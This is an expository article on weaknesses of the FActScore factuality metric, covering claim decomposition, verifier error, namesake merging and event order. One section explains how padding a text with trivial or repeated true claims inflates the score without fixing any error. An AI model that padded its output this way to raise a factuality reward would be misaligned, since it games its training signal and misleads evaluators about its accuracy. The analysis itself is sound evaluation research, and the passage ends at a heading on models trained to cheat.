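# Critiques of FActScore: How Splitting Text into Atomic Claims Distorts the Score, and How the Score Can Be Gamed

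## How FActScore turns a text into a number

FActScore measures the factual accuracy of long texts that language models write. It breaks a text into short statements and reports the percentage that a chosen reference work, usually Wikipedia, supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the metric in *FActScore*, together with a human study of three commercial systems and an automatic version that makes it cheap to test new models. Some training methods have since used FActScore as their feedback signal (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*), so a flaw in the metric can shape how a model writes.

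### Why one verdict is not enough

A chatbot's biography of a person is typically a paragraph or two long and contains dozens of separate statements, some right and some wrong. A single true-or-false verdict on the whole text discards most of that information. Judging each sentence separately only partly helps. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

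Some earlier researchers handled sentences that mix supported and unsupported claims by adding a label for partial support, but that label is subjective and annotators can disagree about when it applies. Others passed a text only if every detail in it was supported. Under that rule, two biographies can both score zero even though Wikipedia supports two thirds of the statements in one and a tenth of those in the other.

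FActScore uses a smaller unit called an "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Since an atomic fact may be false, "subclaim" is a safer word. A human or machine verifier decides whether a given knowledge source supports each subclaim, not whether the subclaim is true in an absolute sense. The knowledge source is whatever body of text the users of the score consider reliable. If that source is Wikipedia and Wikipedia omits a true detail, the detail counts as unsupported.

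### From a biography to a fraction

The procedure starts with the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. Simple rules filter out responses in which the model being tested declines to answer. Decomposition then cuts each remaining response into sentences and each sentence into subclaims. In the original study, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, produced the first list of subclaims, and human annotators revised it. They split subclaims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they often disagreed with how the model had divided the text into claims.

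A second group of annotators compared each subclaim with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. One published example, a sentence listing three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared, yields eight subclaims. Wikipedia supports four of them, including that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show. It does not support the two subclaims that she appeared in the other programmes. The annotators marked the last two subclaims, that each of those other programmes is a TV show, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on an appearance that Wikipedia does not support. The sentence scores 4 out of 8 if irrelevant subclaims are counted and 4 out of 6 if they are not.

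Written out, the definition has two parts:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\, f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

*y* is one response, *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of its subclaims, and *C* is the knowledge source. The indicator equals 1 when the source supports a subclaim and 0 otherwise, so *f(y)* is the share of the response's subclaims that the source supports. The second line averages that share over the set of prompts *X*, excluding prompts that the model *M* does not answer. Each response has equal weight, so a biography with ten subclaims counts as much as one with sixty.

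FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the source supports. Its formula does not measure factual recall, which is how many of the facts that a good answer should contain appear in the text.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Whether the source supports a subclaim is beyond debate.
2. Every subclaim has the same importance.
3. The pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap with one another.

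FActScore uses biographies and Wikipedia because its assumptions hold reasonably well there. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people broadly and is fairly consistent with itself. The fit is still imperfect. When two annotators disagreed about a label, the cause was usually real ambiguity, and only about a fifth of the disagreements were slips. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. The assumption that all facts are equally important is even stronger, since it gives a person's birthplace the same weight as a criminal conviction.

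### The 2023 human study

For the human study, the authors drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They spread the sample evenly across the twenty combinations of five levels of prominence and four regions of the world. Freelance fact-checkers labelled the biographies for about $4 each. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled independently, they agreed on 96% of subclaims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before answering.

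The table gives the study's results in percent. The last column is recalculated from the label shares and does not appear in the original.

| | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore | Irrelevant left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

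ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts and abstained on the rest. Its supported share is 50.0% when abstentions are counted in the denominator. Dividing that by the share of prompts it answered gives the headline figure, 50.0 / 85.8 = 58.3%.

The 8.3 points of irrelevant subclaims remain in that denominator, so they lower the score exactly as unsupported ones do. This is a little surprising, because the annotators' instructions describe irrelevant subclaims as material to remove from the biography without checking. Leaving them out gives 50.0 / 77.5, or 64.5%. The same change adds about 14 points to PerplexityAI's score, since that system often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21.

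Abstention affects the score about as much. InstructGPT almost never declined to answer, while ChatGPT declined for one person in seven. Scoring each abstention as zero, instead of excluding it, would give InstructGPT 42.3% and ChatGPT 50.0%, and would shrink ChatGPT's lead from roughly 16 points to 8. Neither convention is obviously right, because abstaining helps the user when the model has no information about a person, but not when the person is famous.

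The score also depends on which people the biographies describe. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the rarest. The 58.3% is an average over a sample that the authors deliberately filled with obscure names, so a list of celebrities would have produced a much higher number. All three systems also did worse in the later parts of a biography than in the opening.

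### The automatic estimator

Human labelling costs $4 a biography, which is too expensive at scale, so Min and colleagues built an estimator to replace the annotators. InstructGPT splits each biography into subclaims, this time without human revision. A search program then retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page for each subclaim. A language model reads the passages and the subclaim and answers the question "True or False?", with no third option for irrelevant subclaims.

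FActScore tested two models as the verifier: ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's open LLaMA model, called Inst-LLAMA. It also tested an add-on called "nonparametric probability", or NP, which hides each token (a word or part of a word) of the subclaim in turn and estimates from reference text how likely the hidden token is. NP rejects the subclaim if the average likelihood falls below a threshold. In the combined version, LLAMA+NP, a subclaim passes only if both checks accept it. This catches some errors that come from a language model's biases. For example, the language model accepted the false subclaim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but NP rejected it because a passage described him as a Canadian architect.

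The abstract of the paper reports an error rate of under 2%. It is easy to take this to mean that the estimator misjudges fewer than two subclaims in a hundred, but "error rate" here is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimated score of a system and its human score. The figure also depends on choosing the best variant separately for each system:

| Verifier, all but the last with retrieval | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
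|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA+NP | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Inst-LLAMA alone | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Random labels | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |

No single row keeps its error under 2 points for every system. LLAMA+NP is nearly perfect on ChatGPT's biographies but is off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's. This error shrinks PerplexityAI's 13-point lead over ChatGPT to about 3 points. Someone testing a new model has no human score for choosing the right row. The authors acknowledge that the best variant depends on the system, and they advise running both LLAMA+NP and the ChatGPT verifier and reporting how well they agree.

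Random labels come within 8.3 points of the human score for ChatGPT, closer than Inst-LLAMA with retrieval, simply because the true score happens to be near 50%. A small gap between totals is therefore weak evidence that the individual judgments are correct, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If Wikipedia supports 58 of a text's 100 subclaims, a verifier that wrongly rejects 12 of the supported ones and wrongly accepts 12 of the others still gives the text 58%, so its error rate is zero despite 24 misjudgments.

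Errors cancel in a similar way in the real data. Min and colleagues measured how well each verifier picks out unsupported subclaims, using the F1 score, which combines the share of its rejections that are correct with the share of unsupported subclaims that it catches. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT verifier reaches an F1 of 80.2 and LLAMA+NP only 70.5. Yet LLAMA+NP comes within 0.4 points of the human total, while the ChatGPT verifier misses it by 6.8, because most of its mistakes are accepting subclaims that it should reject. The cancelling may do little harm to rankings of systems, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know which statement in a particular text is wrong.

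The authors then used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies of 500 more people, written by twelve models and by humans. The two recommended variants' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across these thirteen sources.

InstructGPT has since gone out of service, and Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the pipeline with open models, using Olmo for decomposition and Gemma as verifier. Over ten of the original models, their scores correlate above 0.99 with those from both of the older settings. The ranking matches that of the ChatGPT-based setting but differs at the top from the LLAMA+NP ranking, which puts ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4. The scores themselves are lower for ChatGPT, which gets 46.5% from OpenFActScore, against 71.6% and 60.4% from the two original settings. Correlation doesn't measure a shift of this kind, so the agreement supports using the metric to rank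 models but gives no reason to trust the percentage itself. Gemma may not be the main cause of the drop. When Lage and Ostermann gave it the human-made subclaims from the 2023 study, it put ChatGPT at 60.0%, close to the human 58.3%. The change of decomposition is therefore a plausible cause, although the two tests used different biographies.

### What the authors conceded, and what critics contest

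In the original paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore ignores recall and that a model can abstain often, or write very little, without penalty. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of subclaims with every score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) later added a measure of factual recall and combined it with precision. Min and colleagues also warn against applying FActScore to nuanced or debatable statements, to sources whose texts frequently conflict, and to human writing that deceives by implication.

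The 58% score belongs to a chatbot from early 2023 and is no guide to current systems. Later scores are not directly comparable with it, because later tests change parts of the pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reuses the biography prompts, but another OpenAI model, o3, extracts only the claims relevant to the prompt and checks them on the web. Measured that way and without web access of its own, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues asked GPT-5 about rivers, natural disasters and car models. They used a small Llama model for both decomposition and checking, took each subject's Wikipedia page as the source, and found a precision of 55% to 67%. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ in both subjects and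 method, but they show that a percentage means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

Later critiques each challenge a particular premise. The formula takes the list of subclaims as given, a premise too basic to appear among the stated assumptions. Wanner and colleagues challenged it in 2024 by showing that the score changes with the method of decomposition. Jiang and colleagues questioned equal weighting the same year by showing that repeated and trivial subclaims can inflate a score, and later proposals weigh facts by importance. The assumption that support is beyond debate is harder to defend when the metric is applied to texts full of opinion, advice or vague generalities instead of biographies. Critics also doubt that any one collection of text is complete and consistent enough to serve as the knowledge source. The choice of source can change the score substantially. When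 Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points.

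## What counts as one claim

FActScore is the share of a text's subclaims that are supported by a source, but texts don't come already divided into subclaims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate this difficulty with a made-up sentence that calls Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". A good decomposition has four subclaims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the sentence scores 2 out of 4.

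Wanner and colleagues look for three qualities in a decomposition. Atomicity means the subclaims are as small as possible. If the list contains only "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", each subclaim includes an error and the score falls to zero. Coverage means the subclaims capture everything the sentence says. A list containing only "Babbage was a mathematician" scores 100% because it omits the errors. Coherence means the subclaims add nothing the sentence does not say. If the splitter also writes that Babbage was an engineer, which is true, and a dancer, which is not, the score is 3 out of 6, the same 50% as before, although a third of the verdicts concern things the text never claimed.

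### How much the method changes the score

The critique's premises are that a FActScore depends on which subclaims reach the verifier, and that those subclaims depend on the method of decomposition as well as on the text. Two methods can therefore give the same text different scores, and that difference comes from the metric, not from the model that wrote the text. This reasoning is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is over how much of every FActScore comes from the metric and whether any one decomposition gives the right score.

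To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues took the biographies from the 2023 automatic study, 500 from each of twelve models, and ran six methods on the unchanged texts. Five of the methods prompt a language model:

- FActScore's own prompt
- a prompt from Chen and colleagues, with different instructions but the same worked examples
- the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia statements and the sources they cite
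- a prompt that supplies a grammatical parse of the sentence
- the authors' own "Russellian" prompt

The sixth, PredPatt, uses rules to extract fragments from a parse, and a language model then turns them into sentences. The LLAMA+NP verifier checked all the lists.

The authors also needed a way to compare the methods themselves, so they defined DecompScore. It reuses FActScore's procedure but gives the verifier the original sentence in place of Wikipedia:

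$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \sum_{a \in D(y)} \mathbb{1}[\,s_a \text{ supports } a\,]$$

*D* is the method, *Y* is the set of passages, and *s<sub>a</sub>* is the sentence that subclaim *a* came from. The result is the average number of supported subclaims per passage, and the authors prefer the method with the highest average.

| Method | Subclaims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (%) | FActScore after filtering (%) |
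|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 37.9 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| Prompt with parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 37.2 |

The scores span 11 points, mostly because of PredPatt, which produces subclaims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Few people would choose it for this job. The scores from the five prompts span only 2.3 points. The ranking of the twelve models changes even less. Four of the six methods give the same order, WiCE's prompt swaps two pairs of neighbouring models, and only PredPatt moves GPT-4 from first place to third.

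The averages hide some larger differences. The Russellian prompt and WiCE's prompt both average 33.0%, although one produces twice as many subclaims as the other. For GPT-4's biographies, the Russellian prompt gives 51.1% and WiCE's gives 54.8%. For Alpaca 13B, a small open model, the figures are 38.9% and 35.1%. The gap between the two models is about 12 points with the Russellian prompt and 20 with WiCE's.

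A sentence from a GPT-4 biography of the mathematician John Nash shows why the score can change. It says that he showed a natural aptitude for mathematics from a young age and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 1948 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. The paper lists the subclaims each method produced. The percentages below, which are derived from those lists but do not appear in the paper, are what the sentence would score if it had one error, in either the year or the university that awarded the degrees.

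| Decomposition | Subclaims | Score if only the year is wrong | Score if only the university is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (the authors) | 12 | 83% | 83% |
| Russellian prompt | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| Prompt with parse | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| WiCE's prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |

FActScore's prompt tends to produce subclaims that each repeat the previous one and add a detail. For example, the first subclaim is that Nash earned the two degrees, the next adds the university, and the last adds the year. An error in an early detail reappears in every later subclaim, so the penalty depends on the order in which the splitter adds the details.

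### The Russellian prompt

Bertrand Russell's logical atomism holds that the simplest facts are properties of individuals or relations between them. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work on sentences about actions, treats events as individuals too. On this view "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" describes a birth, and each detail is a separate statement about that birth:

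$$\exists e\,[\text{Birth}(e) \wedge \text{Of}(e, \text{Song}) \wedge \text{In}(e, \text{Gongju}) \wedge \text{In}(e, \text{South Korea}) \wedge \text{In}(e, 1967)]$$

The paper splits this sentence into five subclaims: Song was born, the birth was in Gongju, the birth was in South Korea, the birth was in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. All 21 worked examples from FActScore's prompt were rewritten by hand in this style. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, since Chen and colleagues' prompt uses the same examples as FActScore's and produces nearly the same lists.

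The language model follows the theory only partly. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy, the paper lists 15 subclaims, but the model produces 8 when given the Russellian prompt. The model does not split the date "April 29, 1980", and it omits the statement that his legacy was rich.

### What DecompScore leaves open

DecompScore is a count, so overlapping subclaims raise it. A splitter that wrote every subclaim twice would double its score. The overlap is milder in the Russellian list for the Nash sentence, which has one subclaim that he earned his degrees in 1948, another that he earned his bachelor's degree in mathematics in 1948, and a third like it for his master's. WiCE's four subclaims cover the whole sentence, but its count is less than half as high. Such overlap seems common. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied Jiang and colleagues' Core filter,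 which removes repeated and uninformative subclaims, and only 24 of the Russellian prompt's 43.5 subclaims per biography remained.

Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the best DecompScore for a passage is hard to determine because no reference decompositions exist. They still treat the best decomposition as giving the most reliable estimate of a text's factual precision, which their experiment does not establish. A high DecompScore shows that a method finds many claims in a sentence, and finer subclaims help locate errors, but neither fact shows that 33.0% is closer to the truth than 35.3%. If no decomposition is uniquely correct, there may be no true percentage to compare these scores with.

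Their more modest, practical recommendation is to delete any subclaim that the original sentence does not support before checking the rest against Wikipedia. That way, subclaims invented by the splitter don't count against the model being tested. The filter removes about one subclaim per biography from the Russellian lists and about four from PredPatt's. It barely narrows the differences between methods, which still span 10 points.

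Scores usually rise after filtering, and the paper concludes that subclaims the sentence does not support are often unsupported by Wikipedia too. The increase probably has other causes as well. With FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT's score rises from 52.2% to 59.9%, while InstructGPT's rises only from 43.6% to 44.0%. The experiment kept refusals in the data, and ChatGPT refused far more often than InstructGPT, so much of its gain may come from filtering out refusals. With WiCE's prompt, Alpaca 13B gains five points, although the filter removes only about one subclaim per ten biographies. If the filtered scores omit FActScore's penalty for short texts, that might explain the gain.

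### Newer splitters make few mistakes

Language models have become much better at splitting text faithfully. In *VETSCORE*, which introduces a metric for answers to veterinary questions, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) inspected the decompositions of 120 text segments, most about a sentence long. They found problems in 11, or 9%. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a segment partly unsplit, two had an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one contained uninformative claims. None of the decompositions added or omitted information. Correcting the faulty lists by hand changed the scores of those segments by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 averaged over the whole sample.

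*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used two large language models to judge whether source texts entailed the claims that three systems extracted from them. On biographies, the source text entailed at least 99% of the claims for every system. On LongFact, a set of longer answers about subjects such as virology and business, the figure ranged from 91% to 99%. The small differences deserve little weight because the judges were models, not people.

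These checks address the concern about coherence, at least for biographies and similar text, but not the one about granularity, because a coarse list and a fine list can both be fully faithful. On LongFact, one of Liu and colleagues' three systems extracted 5,198 claims and another extracted 10,686 from the same answers. The veterinary study compared each faulty list with a corrected list in the same style, so it could not detect the effect of granularity.

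Grading whole sentences instead of single claims can change a score greatly. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded biographies written by five newer models both ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.3% by claims and 46.2% by sentences, since one wrong detail can make a whole sentence count as wrong. The claim-level score leaves out subjective claims, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap. Both methods ranked the five models in the same order, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were a point apart, swapped places.

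### Whether splitting helps the verifier

Even faithful splitting can make checking less accurate, because each extra step can introduce a mistake. MiniCheck, a small verifier from 2024, already worked on whole sentences. Liu and colleagues tested current models on CLEARFACTS, a collection of short claims paired with evidence, and compared checking each claim directly with three kinds of decomposition. With the larger of two Qwen 3.5 models, direct checking reached an F1 score of 86.2, and the three decomposition systems scored between 81.1 and 85.9. With the smaller model, direct checking led by four points. The decomposition systems rejected too many supported claims, because one rejected subclaim is enough to reject the whole claim.

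The veterinary study's results, by contrast, favor splitting. Kartáč and colleagues compared their pipeline with a single prompt that asks a model for the final score of a segment. Across the four models tested with both methods, the pipeline's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.76 with experts' scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.48 for the single prompt's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the single prompt also asked the model to weigh how harmful each error could be, and the experts' scores were themselves built up from subclaims.

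The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. CLEARFACTS tests yes-or-no verdicts on short claims, which a strong model can give directly. The veterinary metric measures how much of a passage its sources support, so it needs some unit to count. Because CLEARFACTS supplies the evidence, it does not show whether smaller subclaims make better search queries.

### True subclaims in a false text

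Checking a subclaim alone ignores its connection to the rest of the text. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a biography written by Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, which says that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer named Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of the same name who died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every subclaim.

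Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the subclaims by the person a reader would take them to be about. It then links each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best and checks the group against that page alone. To test it, they collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share and gave each model five retrieved passages for each name, often about different namesakes. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

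| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama loses 16 points and falls behind Tulu, another open model. It copied retrieved sentences more faithfully than Tulu but was worse at keeping the namesakes apart. The names and passages were easy to confuse, so these gaps don't indicate how the models would do on ordinary biographies. The 2023 estimator is also partly protected against mixing up namesakes because it searches only one person's page, although an ambiguous name doesn't determine which page to search. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the three models correctly but scores Llama 8 points too high.

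Grouping claims by person leaves other connections between them unchecked. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of stories that put true events in a false order. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that she provoked the violence. The benchmark has 1,303 items, drawn from summaries of books and television episodes. For each item, GPT-4o-mini broke the correct summary into a list of events. They shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new story that follows the shuffled order. They set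 the difficulty by the share of event pairs that end up in reverse order, from 80–90% in the easiest version to 5–15% in the hardest.

The test measures how often a metric scores the correct summary above the false one, where 50% is chance. FActScore gets 50.45%. A stronger verifier would not fix this, because the individual events are all in the source and even a perfect verifier would accept them. GPT-4o-mini got 64.23% when it read the whole text at once, and a more capable model might do better.

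DoveScore, the proposed remedy, separates events from descriptions and checks each of them. It then multiplies the share of correct events by a measure of how well their order matches the source. It reaches 65.25%, far above FActScore but only a point above reading the text whole. The Russellian examples partly address this problem with subclaims about order, such as one stating that a man's air force service came after his graduation. But the Russellian prompt splits one sentence at a time, so it cannot record the order of events across a paragraph.

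### Putting the context back

Splitting almost any biography also produces subclaims that are unclear out of context. "He was a director" cannot be checked without knowing who "he" is. Rewriting each subclaim to stand alone can solve this, but it can also change the claim being checked. In an example from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, "He was a director", which is true of Quentin Tarantino, becomes the false claim that Tarantino was an influential director of the 1930s.

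The DnDScore metric gives the verifier both a short subclaim and its longer rewrite, and asks it to judge only the subclaim, using the rewrite as context. In one example, the subclaim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career is true, but the rewrite adds another wrestler's name as his alias. The ordinary verifier rejects the rewrite, while DnDScore accepts the subclaim.

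The paper tests several ways of adding context to subclaims from the same 6,000 biographies. Bare Russellian subclaims score 33.0%. Rewriting them after the split raises the score to 46.0%, and the DnDScore variants range from 41.5% to 61.5%. The choice of method therefore changes the score by up to 28.5 points, far more than the choice among the five prompts did. Part of the rise is legitimate, since the verifier often rejected a true statement only because it contained an unexplained "she". Part of it may be inflation, because the highest figure comes from adding context before splitting, which can produce the same easy subclaim, such as Tarantino being an American filmmaker, from one sentence after another. The paper's support for the new verdicts is a set of worked examples, which don't show which percentage is closest to what a human checker would find.

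TriQua keeps context attached to a fact but counts it separately. Liu and colleagues write a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and add qualifiers when the fact needs them. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes one triple with two qualifiers, for the date and the exclusion. The triple and each qualifier count as one unit each, and the score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, two of the three units are still supported. VeriScore, another metric, keeps such details inside a single claim, so the same mistake would make the whole claim unsupported.

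TriQua's scores correlate at about 0.9 with the human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 human study. Its average error is 8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model that runs it. Both rival systems have larger errors in every comparison, though often by less than a point. The human scores are based on FActScore-style subclaims, so agreement with them partly reflects whether a method counts in similar units.

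Neither repair keeps claims atomic. A rewritten subclaim contains several pieces of information, and a qualifier such as "2026" is meaningless without its triple. If the population figure were wrong, TriQua's published rule could still count the date and the exclusion as supported, because it rejects only the units that contain the marked error. The sentence would then get two thirds of the credit, even though the two supported details describe a false number. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such dependent details as irrelevant.

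## Which claims should count: repetition, trivia and importance

Even with a faultless decomposition, a writer can raise a FActScore without correcting a single error, because every subclaim has the same weight. Adding statements that are almost certain to be true is enough. Suppose the source supports *s* of a text's *n* subclaims and the writer adds *k* safe ones. The new score is

$$\frac{s+k}{n+k} = \frac{s}{n} + \frac{k\,(n-s)}{n\,(n+k)}$$

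The last term is positive whenever the text contains an unsupported subclaim, and the total approaches 1 as *k* grows. A biography with 5 supported subclaims out of 10 scores 50%. Adding ten safe subclaims raises the score to 75% (15 out of 20), and adding forty raises it to 90%, but all five errors remain. If the source supports only a share *q* of the additions, the score moves towards *q*, so padding still raises the score whenever it is more reliable than the rest of the text.

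*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of safe claims, which are vague statements that are true of anybody and restatements of the fact the model is most confident in. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is a human gets a perfect score.

Some padding appears even when nobody is trying to game the score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lists examples from SAFE, a metric that reuses FActScore's decomposition prompt. SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping subclaims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Another of its subclaims was that 3.2 is a number.

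### Penalties for short answers

FActScore's published formula ignores length, but the code that Min (2023) released multiplies each text's score by a penalty:

$$\text{penalty}(n) = \begin{cases} e^{\,1-10/n} & n \le 10 \\ 1 & n > 10 \end{cases}$$

The penalty for short texts leaves a text with five subclaims 37% of its score, and one with two subclaims 2%. It has no effect from ten subclaims upwards, which is about two sentences. It therefore doesn't discourage padding in a biography of normal length, and in a very short one it increases the gain from padding. A text with 3 supported subclaims out of 5 scores 22% after the penalty. Padding it with five more supported subclaims brings it to 8 out of 10 and removes the penalty, so it scores 80%. The code also returns the score without the penalty, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which score each one reports.

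SAFE and VeriScore use a stronger safeguard, F1@K, which combines precision with a rough measure of recall:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}, \qquad P=\frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

*S* is the number of supported claims, and *K* is the number that earns full recall. With *K* = 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 0.10, so very short answers no longer score well. Padding an answer with safe claims still raises its score. The biography with 5 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1@K of 0.33. After ten safe additions, all three are 0.75. Precision rose by half, while F1@K more than doubled, because each safe claim improves both precision and recall until the text has *K* supported claims.

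The choice of *K* is also debatable. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers for a domain, so it depends on which models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing *K* affected their results more than any of the five training methods they compared. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider *K* too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims alongside precision, though padding inflates that count too.

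### How Core selects claims

Jiang and colleagues propose Core, a filter that accepts subclaims from any splitter and passes only some of them to the verifier.

1. **Surprise.** The user supplies "bleached" claims that hold for almost anything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including that X is a person, that X breathes and that somebody knows X. A language model estimates how probable each subclaim is given each bleached claim. The subclaim's weight is the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities, so a predictable subclaim weighs little.
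2. **Triviality.** A second model looks for subclaims that a bleached claim entails outright. Their weight drops just below zero, which keeps them out of the selection. (The formula in the paper's appendix has this condition the wrong way round, but the text makes the purpose clear.)
3. **Repetition.** An entailment model compares the subclaims in pairs. If one entails the other, Core may select only one of them.
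4. **Faithfulness.** The entailment model also compares each subclaim with the sentence it came from. At least a set share *p* of the selected subclaims must follow from their sentences.

Core then chooses the heaviest set that satisfies these conditions:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i, \qquad \sum_i f_i x_i \ \ge\ p \sum_i x_i$$

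Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if Core selects subclaim *i* and 0 otherwise, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the subclaim is faithful to the sentence it came from. The score is the share of the selected subclaims that the source supports.

Suppose the original ten subclaims in the padded biography are distinct and informative. If the ten additions are platitudes such as "X exists", Core drops them all and the score returns to 50% (5 out of 10). If they all restate one of the supported subclaims, Core keeps only one of the eleven versions, because they entail one another, and the score is again 50%. But if they are ten separate facts about the country where the person was born, Core keeps them all and the score stays at 75%. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues offer an optional factor that zeroes the weight of subclaims from sentences that a language model judges irrelevant.

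Core uses the weights only to choose which of two conflicting subclaims to keep, and then counts every kept subclaim equally. A near-certain statement that no bleached claim strictly entails, such as "X went to school", can still earn full credit. Core also doesn't penalize a text for containing few facts, so one that restates a single true fact twenty times should be reduced to one subclaim and score 100%.

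Core also affects granularity. FActScore's own prompt tends to produce series of subclaims in which each one adds detail to the one before and so entails it. Core keeps only one subclaim from each series, normally the most detailed. An error then lowers the score by the same amount wherever it enters the series, so the order of the details stops mattering, but the subclaim Core keeps is no longer atomic.

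A similar preference for combined claims keeps a text from earning credit by hedging. If a text says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the two claims must be true. Core can instead select the combined claim, which is false, so the text gets no credit.

### Models trained to cheat

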